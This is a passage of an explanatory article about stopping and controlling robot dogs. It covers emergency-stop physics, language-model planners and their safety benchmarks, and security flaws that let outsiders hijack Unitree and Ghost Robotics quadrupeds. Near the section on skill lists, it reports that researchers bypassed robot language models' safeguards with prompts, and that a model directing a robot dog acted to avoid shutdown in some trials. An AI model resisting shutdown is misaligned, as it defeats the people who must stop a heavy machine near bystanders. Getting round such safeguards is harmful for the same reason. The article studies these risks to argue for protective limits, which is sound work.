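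A slow link delays both the operator's picture and the stop command. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, treats delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for handheld controllers. If the picture and command delays total 0.2 seconds and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, Spot travels 1.4 metres at top speed before it starts to stop. With another metre for stopping (the maximum for the wired stop on flat ground), the total is 2.4 metres. At the default speed it is 1.8 metres. If a person steps out two metres ahead, the operator can probably stop Spot in time at the default speed but might not at top speed.

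Sabouri gives a much stricter figure for stairs, where a delay of 50 milliseconds, which would barely affect a wheeled robot, can make a quadruped miss the moment when a swinging foot has to take the robot's weight. The robot may then tumble. This figure seems most relevant to robots whose foot timing depends on data sent over the link. Spot's onboard software places its feet, so 50 milliseconds of radio delay should not topple it, though a badly timed command still might. Boston Dynamics tells operators not to suspend or rapidly change their commands while Spot is on stairs, and warns that stopping it there harms its stability.

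A stop command sent by radio is least dependable in crowds, where the robot could hit the most people. An older manual, Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, rules out using the robot at conferences and sporting events, partly because people's devices may interfere with the operator's ability to control or monitor it.

### Flat ground, stairs and a trapped person

The energy a robot can release in a fall is its mass times gravity times the height it drops:

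$$E = m\,g\,h$$

Spot weighs 32.7 kg with its battery. It is 61 cm tall when walking and 19 cm when sitting, so if the motors cut out on flat ground, the body drops about 42 cm. The fall releases 135 joules by this estimate, which is slightly high because the legs fall less far than the body. Most of the energy goes into the floor under the robot. If nobody is within reach, either stop level is acceptable, and CUT is faster.

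Adding an arm makes the outcome of a sudden stop less predictable. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) explains that the arm goes limp along with the legs and may end up stretched out in any direction. The manual calls the robot's exact position after a sudden stop "entirely unpredictable" and tells operators to allow 1.2 metres in front and behind, and 2 metres on each side.

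A robot can fall much farther on a staircase. Twelve steps, each 18 cm high, rise 2.16 metres, and a Spot that fell from the top could release about 690 joules, compared with the 42 it carries when walking at full speed on level ground. Sabouri considers 225 joules, the energy of a 50 kg robot moving at three metres per second, enough to cause severe injury. The falling Spot would lose some energy on each step it hit, so a person at the bottom would not take all 690 joules, but CUT is still plainly dangerous when people are below.

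For this reason, Spot responds differently to ordinary stop commands on stairs. According to the older manual, a robot that lost its link on stairs would try to sit after three seconds and might slide or fall. According to the 2023 instructions, Spot first tries to leave the staircase, going up or down and overriding other movement commands. This is probably safer for people below, but the robot may keep walking towards them after receiving a stop command. The emergency stop overrides this behaviour and cuts the power wherever the robot is. Boston Dynamics tells people to stay off the stairs and at least two metres from the bottom while Spot is using them, which is hard to arrange in an apartment building.

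Suppose Spot has slipped and is pressing someone's leg against a wall. Pausing the robot leaves its motors on, and its legs may push harder as it tries to balance. Making it sit moves its hips and knees, and the older manual warns that powered joints can break or amputate fingers. Cutting the power ends the pushing, and Boston Dynamics lists accidental entrapment as a reason to use the emergency stop. But up to the robot's full weight would then rest on anyone underneath, and Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* calls for two people to lift it.

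The joints go limp by design when the power is cut. Boston Dynamics reasons that legs locked in a random position would probably leave the robot unbalanced, and that stiff limbs would make impacts worse if it fell. Limp joints should also make it easier to free a trapped person, because a helper can move a leg aside.

Whoever stops the robot therefore has to see its surroundings to choose the right kind of stop. The 2023 instructions permit the emergency stop only when the person pressing it can fully see Spot and its surroundings. An operator standing nearby can meet that condition, but a supervisor in a control room usually cannot, because the cameras may not show who is at the foot of the stairs. The supervisor would do better to start with SETTLE_THEN_CUT.

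### Whether a bystander can stop it

The older manual required everyone to stay at least two metres from a working Spot, and the operator had to make sure that anyone who might come close had received safety training. It also ruled out sites with children or untrained people. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, guidance from a company that mounts its own equipment on Spot, repeats the two-metre distance. Spot is half a metre wide, so keeping two metres clear on both sides takes a strip 4.5 metres across, which is wider than many pavements.

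The 2023 instructions do mention bystanders, but on the assumption that a robot on an automatic route will meet them only for very brief moments. According to the instructions, Spot is intended for industrial sites or places with restricted or controlled access. A police force or security firm that takes one onto a public street is using it outside the setting the manufacturer wrote them for.

A bystander cannot use the tablet or the stop service, because anyone who operates the robot needs an account, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024). Spot also has a button on its back, which the two companies that document it describe differently. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, written for customers who use Spot with DroneDeploy's software, describes it as a hardware emergency stop that cuts motor power. Boston Dynamics' older manual describes it as a motor lockout,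 which operators press after turning off the motors from the controller and before handling the robot. The lockout disconnects the motors mechanically, and software cannot turn them back on while it is engaged.

The button on this quadruped is a poor way for the public to stop it. A frightened person would have to know about the button, approach a robot they should keep away from, and press it at about knee height, possibly while the robot is walking away. The robot would then collapse at their feet. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows another quadruped, the RBQ, with an emergency push button on its rear. That button should be easier to recognise, but a person still has to get within arm's length to press it.

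Satyress, a Californian start-up, has published instructions for disabling its robot, ThreeHalves. The design is a horned, centaur-like machine about two metres tall, with mounts for tools such as chainsaws, which a person would steer from a distance. Newsweek's *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that people can stop it by piercing its air reservoirs, after which brakes and pin locks hold it still. Satyress also says the robot would struggle with standard doorways and could not turn round in some narrow hallways, so people would know where to run. According to myweekend.ru's *Калифорнийский стартап представил робота-кентавра для опасных миссий*, the operator first tries to halt the robot with a raised palm, and if that fails, a special gun punctures the tanks on its chest and back.

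None of this has been tested in public. bzh.life's *Стартап створив двометрового робота-кентавра* notes that Satyress has released only still images, diagrams and descriptions, with no video of the robot moving. ThreeHalves would lock its joints when it lost air pressure, whereas Spot lets its joints go limp. Locking might keep a wide, four-legged machine upright if it stopped with its feet well placed, but it could also leave someone pinned under a rigid limb. The instructions are also of limited use to a bystander, because few people carry anything that can pierce an air tank, and the Newsweek article points out that shooting a malfunctioning robot may be illegal.

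The main objection to a stop that anyone can use is that people will misuse it. Boston Dynamics' security white paper lists preventing unauthorised operation "or disruption" among its objectives, and a stranger pressing a stop button would clearly be disruption. A thief could immobilise a robot before carrying it off, and someone wanted by the police could halt the robot sent to find them. A prank on a staircase could make a 32.7 kg robot fall onto the people below. Remote access is even riskier because an attacker need not be near the robot, and one security flaw has already exposed a robot dog's stop command to outsiders.

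The objection is strong against a public button that cuts power, but weaker against one that triggers a gentler stop. Escalators have emergency buttons within everyone's reach, even though a sudden halt can make people fall, because somebody may be caught in the machinery when no staff are nearby. A public button on Spot could alert a supervisor and trigger the ordinary stop, in which the robot leaves any stairs, sits down and switches off. Pranksters could still waste the operator's time, but they would be much less likely to hurt anyone. Only people trained to judge when a fall is acceptable would be able to cut the power immediately. But a person pinned against a wall needs the power off at once, and the gentler stop might make things worse for them. Standards bodies are drafting separate rules for robots that balance actively.

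## Robot dogs directed by language models

A robot dog given an open-ended instruction may plan its actions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody has written the steps beforehand, so an operator has to work out what the robot is trying to do in order to stop it in time.

### From an instruction to a movement

Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains how Spot tidied shoes and cans by following a handwritten list in the demonstration. The engineers connected Spot to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that takes in text and pictures. They gave it a small set of actions: go to a location, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it, and put it down. Each action is a "tool", a small script that turns the model's output into commands for Spot's ordinary software.

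Suppose one task on the list is to take the shoes by the front door and put them on the rack. The model calls the tool that sends Spot to the door, then requests a picture. It finds a shoe in the picture and calls the pickup tool with that shoe as the target. Spot's own software plans the reach and keeps the robot balanced. The tool then returns a short report, for example that Spot has the shoe or that its gripper was already full, and the model uses the report to choose its next call. The model continues until it treats the job as done. The company compares the model to an operator with a tablet, who marks an object on the screen and leaves the details to the robot.

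A language model can also write a complete program and let the robot run it. The program can respond to a person who walks into the room only if it includes an instruction to look. When the model directs the robot through tool calls instead, that person may show up in the next picture it receives.

Newer planners can monitor the robot while it moves. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans the next step while the robot carries out the current one. In sample code from Google's developer guide, the application sends the model a message every second. If the step is going well, the model just acknowledges the message. If the step is complete, the model calls the next one, and if the whole task is complete, it resets and notifies the user. The code labels this message a heartbeat, but unlike the heartbeat in Spot's stop service, it only prompts the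 model to check progress again.

### Where errors enter

The first source of error is the camera image. Spot's front cameras sit low and show little of a raised surface, so the engineers had to explain in the tool's description when to use the gripper camera. Their first descriptions, such as "take a picture", were too brief to produce the behaviour they expected, and small changes in wording made a noticeable difference. This makes development quick, but rewriting one sentence may also change what the robot does in rooms where nobody has tested it.

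The model also has to determine from images whether a step has worked. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's commentary that reproduces figures from Google's charts, reports that ER 2 scored 82.4% at detecting success from video. It scored lower, 57.4%, at sorting video frames into five stages of progress, but still did better than the models Google compared it with. If a robot dog searching a building wrongly classifies a flat as checked, it moves on to the next door, and the operator may see no sign of the error.

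Distance is another weak point. Beyond the four-metre range of Spot's depth cameras, a planner without extra sensors has to estimate it from the picture. If a camera at height $H$ sees a person's feet at an angle $\theta$ below the horizon, then on flat ground the distance is

$$d = \frac{H}{\tan\theta}$$

For a camera half a metre above the ground and a person five metres away, the line from the camera to the person's feet slopes down at 5.7 degrees. If the angle is measured one degree too small, the person would appear to be about six metres away. The same error in angle causes a larger error in distance when the camera is low, as on a robot dog.

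Instructions can also be ambiguous. "Check on the man in flat 12" could mean knocking, looking through an open door or going in. A human assistant would probably ask which was meant, but the actions Boston Dynamics allowed in its demonstration did not include asking a person to clarify an instruction.

Finally, replies can be slow. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one general-purpose model took about 20 seconds to check a single proposed action in tests with a robot arm. Spot would cover 18 metres in that time at its default speed, so a robot with such a planner has to stop and wait between actions. ER 2 is much faster, but Utomo notes that its streaming service accepts only one picture a second. At top speed, Spot can travel 1.6 metres between pictures, and farther while the model processes each one. The layers below the planner are therefore still needed to avoid a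 child who runs out.

### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how a language model could help people work with a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, formed two random teams of four. Only one team could use Claude, and each had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball.

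In the first of three phases, the teams drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to nudge the ball back to a patch of artificial grass. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. In the third, the robot had to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

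The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot, for which online instructions varied in accuracy. The other team wrongly discarded the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, and it got lidar data only near the end of the day.

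The team without Claude was faster at writing a steering program and at working out how to track the robot's position. But its steering program relied on occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video. The team with Claude nearly solved the tracking task in about the same time, but found its map was flipped and spent time on a different approach before going back to fix the error. It also trained its robot to recognise green balls, which caused trouble when the ball lay on green grass. By evening its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it about, but could not bring it back.

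The near-collision happened while the team without Claude was still trying to connect. The other team, using a program that Claude had largely written, ordered its robot forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the rival team's table was less than five metres away. The robot walked straight at the people at the table until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic attributes the mistake to the human team members' arithmetic.

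The robot did what its authorised users had ordered, but it was still out of control in the sense that matters to the people at the table. An order of that form does not depend on what is in front of the robot. If the robot's sensors had detected the table, the one-metre barrier from the earlier example would have started to slow the robot two metres from the table and kept it at least one metre away.

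Anthropic tried to measure how much Claude helped non-experts program a robot. The trial gives only a rough estimate because it involved two teams and lasted one day. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been unusually disoriented, and the gap would probably be smaller among people less familiar with AI. The trial did not test whether a model can run a robot dog safely among people. The scored tasks involved connecting to the robot, programming it and working with a ball. The event most relevant to public safety was an accident that was not scored.

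Anthropic repeated part of the experiment with no human team. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and ran three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task.

| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
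| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Five tasks, including one that only the team with Claude finished | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.1, the model of the previous summer, could not do these tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 was at least ten times faster than the human teams on every task that either team had finished, but it still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot into line behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. Fetching requires a quick correction each time the ball rolls the wrong way, which people steering by hand learned to do with some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball, and Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could too, given more time and supporting software.

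Anthropic has since tested models on finding and following a target with a flying drone, and expects that off-the-shelf robots will become nearly as easy for models to use as software tools. If so, far more people will be able to write new behaviour for a robot dog, including people who don't understand the program they are running. There was a hint of this lack of understanding in 2025, when participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software library.

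### What Google DeepMind measures

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests how planners behave around people. It released the planner ER 2 on 30 July 2026 as part of the Gemini Robotics 2 family. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how ER 2 plans and talks to people, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns pictures and words into motor commands. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a planner can supervise a VLA safely.

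Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities the benchmark covers. The planner should refuse tasks that break an operating limit. It should trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should avoid giving the VLA tasks it is unlikely to complete, and ask a human for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear.

DeepMind's launch post gives no score for ASIMOV-Agentic, and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to a separate safety technical report for the results. The benchmark's short public description also omits the rule for counting a refusal or a request for help. That rule makes a large difference because a useless planner could avoid breaking any limit by refusing everything, or avoid acting on a misunderstanding by asking for help at every door.

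Zhu and colleagues show one way to handle this in their own benchmark for robot arms. When the task is harmful, a timely refusal counts as a safe success. When the task is acceptable but the obvious way of doing it is dangerous, only finishing it safely counts as a safe success. If a hazard appears midway, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell, stopping in time counts as a success. If the robot never picks up the dumbbell, the result counts as safe and incomplete.

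DeepMind did publish results for two narrower tests, one on following safety instructions and one on noticing people nearby. These are the figures as Utomo transcribes them:

| Model | Safety instructions | People nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6 had come out in April, so the improvement took about four months. If a planner that scored 93% in the test also misjudged 7% of encounters in public, a robot dog that passed 50 people a day would make three or four mistakes daily. Some might be needless stops, which are much less serious than failing to notice a person, but the score does not separate the two. The test scenes may also be harder or easier than a real pavement.

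Hansen and Xu report in the release that ER 2 halted a two-legged humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. Such a halt depends on ER 2 noticing the person, so it cannot replace an emergency stop. Hansen and Xu also demonstrate Spot's usefulness by showing it fetch a snack on a spoken or written request, but they give no safety score for this task. DeepMind's description of ASIMOV-Agentic does not name any robots.

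In the model card, DeepMind tells users to exercise discretion before using the model in public environments and rules out safety-critical work, including any area where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Using a 32 kg robot on a crowded staircase seems to fall within that exclusion. According to Utomo, Google's terms also require developers to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people come near the robot. This would be very hard to do on a street.

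*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but does not certify the whole machine or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The same planner, even with excellent scores, could be acceptable on a Spot in a fenced substation but unacceptable on one outside a school.

### Whether a list of skills is enough

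Fazl Barez, who leads research on technical AI governance at Oxford, argues in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that traditional tests and boundaries do not work for these robots. A factory arm repeats a fixed program, so engineers can map its path and put a cage around it. A robot with a language model interprets the room it is in and plans on the spot. Barez argues that nobody can predict from bench tests what it will do with an unfamiliar object in a kitchen or hospital, so nobody can bound its behaviour beforehand.

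Barez's other main premise is that the safety of an action depends on context. Pouring from a kettle involves the same tilt and flow whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a list of forbidden movements would have to allow both or forbid both. Barez adds that current models are bad at judging context in real time, and concludes that robots need safety layers that work even when the model is wrong.

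Boston Dynamics' planner for Spot could not invent new abilities or do anything outside the robot's programming interface. The company's engineers say this keeps the robot's behaviour predictable.

The answer does show that the premise about bounds is too strong, because engineers can bound some properties of a plan they have never seen. If no tool can move Spot faster than 0.9 metres per second, no sequence of tools can either. The same applies to a line on the map that no tool will cross. More generally, if every skill preserves a property whenever it holds, every sequence of skills does too, so engineers can check the skills one at a time. Barez's own remedy relies on this kind of bound, since it includes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

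They can't test all the plans, though. With five tools and ten steps, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences, before counting the choice of place and object at each step. Many would fail immediately, because Spot can't put down something it isn't holding, but far too many would remain to test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about combinations of instructions, scenes and human behaviour, and recommends checks that run while the robot works.

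Software also has to enforce the list. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested a language model in charge of a group of robots. Without a list of available skills, nearly half of the model's planned actions did not exist. With the list, 96% were valid. But when software did not enforce the list, the rate of false dispatch (sending commands that named an unknown skill or did not fit the robot's current state) was still 23%. Enforcement brought that rate to zero and blocked all eight faults that the researchers had planted. With so few faults, the 95% interval for the share blocked extends down to 68%.

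Context is much harder to put in a list. Suppose the tools let a robot dog walk to a location and stand there. Standing in front of a stairwell door is harmless on most nights, but in a fire it blocks the way out. The robot uses the same tool, coordinates and speed in both cases. An engineer could forbid stopping at stairwell doors, but would have to anticipate that case and every other one like it. The reply doesn't answer this part of Barez's argument. The robot in Project Fetch nearly hit a table full of people just by walking forward, its most basic skill.

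Zhu and colleagues put six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in charge of a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The share of runs with actual or potential harm ranged from about 9% to 77%. In one run, the arm dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and an ordinary collision check would have allowed the movement. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a robot dog would do harm, but the trials show that a machine that can make only a few kinds of movement can still do the wrong thing.

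The claim that models judge context badly may not last, given how much ER 2 improved in four months. Extra checking also helps. Zhu and colleagues used a second, faster model to compare the task and each proposed action with the camera images. Harm fell for all six planners, and four caused none on the physical arm, though 13 physical tasks provide only weak evidence of a low rate. However, some of the models became so cautious around real people that they struggled with tasks they had done smoothly in simulation. A robot dog this cautious might spend much of its time standing still on a busy pavement.

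Researchers, including Barez, have used prompts to bypass the safeguards of language models on robots. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model directing a robot dog acted to avoid being switched off in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Both are reasons to keep speed limits and stop functions where the model cannot alter them.

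Limits set outside the planner also stay in place when the model changes, which happens often. Google retired ER 1.5, the version in Boston Dynamics' demonstration, in April 2026, and scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down at the end of August. Boston Dynamics says that its inspection product receives improvements to the Gemini model automatically. A month of testing an errand with one version gives an owner little evidence about how the next will behave, but a speed cap in Spot's own software applies to both.

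## Security flaws that let outsiders command robot dogs

A speed cap or stop function protects people only while outsiders cannot change it, so controllability also requires keeping unauthorised people out. Since 2025, security researchers have reported ways for outsiders to command robot dogs from two makers, Unitree in China and Ghost Robotics in the United States.

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) points out that a flaw in a robot can harm the person standing next to it, unlike a website flaw, which leaks data. The amount of harm depends partly on the robot's model. Sabouri estimates that quadrupeds moving at full speed carry 50 to 900 joules of energy.

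### The tunnel in the Go1

In 2025 the German security firm Think Awesome reported that Unitree had installed a remote-access tunnel, a standing connection to an outside server, in its Go1 robot dog without telling customers. According to the firm's findings, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 408*, anyone with the key to the service could look through the cameras of every robot on the tunnel network, log in to its computer and control it remotely.

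Nobody outside the company seems to know why the tunnel was there. Clark considers whether the Chinese state wanted it or whether it was a leftover control interface for robots sold in China. Go1 owners were equally exposed either way, but the explanation affects the remedy. An update can fix a mistake, but owners who suspect the maker have little reason to trust its updates.

### A flaw that could spread between robots

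On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre publicly disclosed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that the flaw gave an attacker within short radio range complete control of the robot. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris said that an attacker could instead plant hidden software that sends out data and stops the owner from installing firmware updates, including a fix for the flaw.

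The researchers also warned that a hijacked robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a security research group, describes how an attacker might take over a robot at a hostage situation or bomb call, then walk it towards others. An infected robot dog can walk within range of other machines by itself, whereas someone has to carry an infected laptop.

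Some evidence suggests that an attack can spread from one robot to another. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Olivier Laflamme used newer flaws in the G1 to show that one hijacked humanoid could attack another. He tested this on only two robots, in one room.

How far an attack would spread depends on how often robots meet. If a hijacked robot comes close to $c$ new robots of an affected model each week, its owner takes $w$ weeks to clean it, and a share $p$ of the other robots already have a fix, it will take over on average

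$$R = c\,w\,(1-p)$$

others. The attack dies out if $R$ is below 1. A hobbyist's robot that meets one other every 50 weeks and stays infected for ten has an $R$ of at most 0.2, even if nobody has installed a fix. A rental robot that meets one a week would have an $R$ of 10, and over 90% of the others would need the fix before the attack died out. These rates are invented, and the formula assumes that every attempt on an unfixed robot succeeds.

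The dates below come from AHA!'s notice, except Unitree's public statement, which IEEE Spectrum reported.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Researchers first contact Unitree |
| 20 July | Unitree indicates that a fix may take years |
| 20 September | Researchers publish the flaw |
| 29 September | Unitree says that it has completed most fixes and will release them soon |
| 7 October | Recent updates still do not fix the flaw |

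Makris and Finisterre published their findings 129 days after first contact with Unitree. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, from the Spanish robot security company Alias Robotics, sets a 90-day deadline for new flaws. Any deadline is a compromise, because publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as owners. Every Go2 and B2 with current firmware was open to attack when the findings came out. But Unitree had stopped answering the pair in July, and if they had kept quiet for the years it had mentioned, owners would have had no reason to take precautions.

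Before publishing, Makris and Finisterre tried to alert the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. Makris said the force ignored them.

It is still unclear whether Unitree has fixed the 2025 flaw in its robot dogs. AHA!'s timeline ends on 7 October with the flaw still unfixed. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more flaws in the Go2 that let an outsider run programs on the robot. One was in firmware version 1.1.11, which is newer than any Go2 version AHA! lists as tested, so an owner who had kept the robot up to date could still have been exposed.

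Unitree handled the G1 flaws of 2026 much better. It fixed its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published the findings in late August. The status of the firmware fix was unclear for longer. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described the fixed versions as unverified, and in early September Xakep could not tell whether users had the patches. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that Unitree had released firmware on 1 September that should block the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it. Unitree paid $6,700 in rewards to Laflamme, who praised its security team for responding quickly. This response is encouraging for how Unitree might handle future flaws, but the new firmware is for the humanoid and doesn't show whether the Go2 or B2 is secure.

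### The stop command on the Vision 60

*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, a notice published on 27 July 2026 by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. INCIBE rated all three as high severity.

The first flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and use its commands, including the emergency stop. The second lets an intruder join while the operator is connected, watch the video and partly interact with the robot without the operator noticing. The third lets an intruder on the local network disconnect the operator's controller and keep them from regaining control.

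An outsider could do harm with the stop command alone. The Vision 60 weighs 51 kg, so a fall down the 2.16-metre staircase from the earlier example could release about 1,080 joules. Whether a stop would cause that fall depends on how the robot responds to the command, but Boston Dynamics' warnings about stopping Spot on stairs suggest that it could. Steering the robot is also dangerous, because at top speed it has about 230 joules of kinetic energy, just over Sabouri's figure for severe injury.

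Losing the use of the controller is probably worse, because the operator can see the danger but can't do anything about it from a distance. An automatic stop triggered by a failed link may not help either. If the intruder's commands arrive normally, the robot still has a working link, and bystanders would see it walking as usual.

INCIBE reported in July that there was no solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found the same line in the notice on 4 December. Ghost Robotics may have given its customers a fix without announcing it, but an owner of a Vision 60 with app version 5.5.0 has no public assurance that the robot is safe from these attacks. These were not the company's first published flaws, since Sabouri's survey, which covers work up to December 2025, already cites some.

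### Counting flaws and counting attacks

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 897 (79%) of the 1,134 records the group assessed describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby. Only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

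Those totals include AI software and drones. The database has 255 records specific to robots:

| Robot-specific records | Number | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

The group stresses that the last figure is its own analysis of what could happen and does not count proven attacks. The true share of fixed flaws could be higher than half, because makers may have fixed some flaws quietly, without the database having confirmed evidence of it. Still, the database has such evidence for 90% of the AI software flaws, so record-keeping seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

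VicOne, a security firm that sells protection for robots, helped build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move into Critical Missions* calls the community vendor-neutral, but the group's listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of its hacking village. VicOne benefits when buyers worry about robot security, which is a reason to want an outside check on the safety judgements, though not to doubt the count of published flaws.

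A flaw database also reflects which robots researchers can obtain. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Sabouri found only a handful of security studies that apply directly to quadrupeds. An expensive robot may have few recorded flaws simply because few people have looked for them.

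None of these sources records an outsider injuring someone with a hijacked robot dog. Makris restarted a robot, Laflamme worked on robots in a room, and INCIBE marks all three Vision 60 flaws as not exploited. The physical danger is an inference from what the robots can do once somebody controls them. The inference is strong because steering a 51 kg robot into a person then requires no further technical step, but it can't be used to estimate how often anyone will try.

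The lack of recorded attacks is only weak reassurance, because an owner would have trouble recognising an attack. An intruder can join a Vision 60 session unnoticed, and a fall caused by an attacker might look like an ordinary malfunction. The journalist whose Go2 collapsed in Washington could not say why it fell, although nothing suggests an attack.

### Updates, isolated networks and disclosure

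People who oppose new rules can point to the process of reporting and patching flaws, which already works for some robots and fixes the fault itself, whatever country the robot comes from. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a critical flaw in software from Universal Robots, which makes robotic arms for factories. The researcher reported it through official channels, the company issued a patch, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when the details came out.

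Patching a flaw depends on the maker responding and the owner installing the patch. In 2025 Unitree did not respond adequately, and AHA! found the flaw still open almost five months after the first contact. A fix in the maker's cloud service, like the one for the G1, leaves the owner with nothing to install. But it also requires the robot to rely on the maker's servers, which is what worried people about the Go1.

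Owners waiting for a fix are usually advised to isolate the robot. Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and disabling their Bluetooth, but acknowledges that ordinary owners can't disable the Bluetooth themselves: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Isolation also protects other devices in the building. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes an audit in which Mayoral-Vilches's team found that an attacker could use a G1 to attack the network around it.

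A separate network makes a Vision 60 harder to reach, but an intruder who gets onto that network still needs no login. A network connected to a company's other systems may offer less protection than it used to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run of a UK AI Security Institute test. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models also began with access to the network, so the test does not show that they could reach a robot on a fully separate network.

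### Security duties and bans by country

The best argument for legal duties is that when security is left to makers and buyers, bystanders bear part of the risk. An owner can weigh a low price against poor security, install updates, or keep the robot at home. Someone who meets the robot in a corridor made none of those choices and cannot find out what firmware it runs.

Such duties could include a deadline for fixing reported flaws, a minimum period of updates and an independent audit before sale. Mayoral-Vilches's team calls for mandatory audits, robots that accept only firmware with a valid digital signature, and a review of public purchasing contracts. Audits would cost small makers more relative to their size, and a robot can pass one and still have an undiscovered flaw. A deadline is cheaper and addresses the delay in 2025, when Unitree knew about the flaw but took months to announce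 any fix.

Purchase bans by country of origin respond to a different worry, that the maker or its government might be the intruder. The Go1's tunnel gives this worry some support, as does the audit of the G1, which found that the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Updates don't resolve the worry, because they come from the company under suspicion. An isolated network could block the connection, but police using a robot on the street may need a mobile link.

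Banning robots by country of origin, though, is a poor way to protect the public in general. A ban on Chinese robots would have kept out the Go1 but left the American Vision 60 on sale, with three serious flaws and no reported fix. In 2017, IOActive's researchers found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, from makers that included SoftBank of Japan, Universal Robots of Denmark, UBTECH of China and Rethink Robotics of the United States. A ban could push buyers towards a less secure robot from an approved country.

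A rule against undisclosed remote access would have covered the Go1's tunnel and would apply equally to an American maker that did the same. Auditors would have to check compliance, and they might miss a well-hidden connection. That risk may justify excluding some suppliers from sales to bomb squads and armies, which foreign governments have reason to target. The case for exclusion is much weaker for universities and shops.

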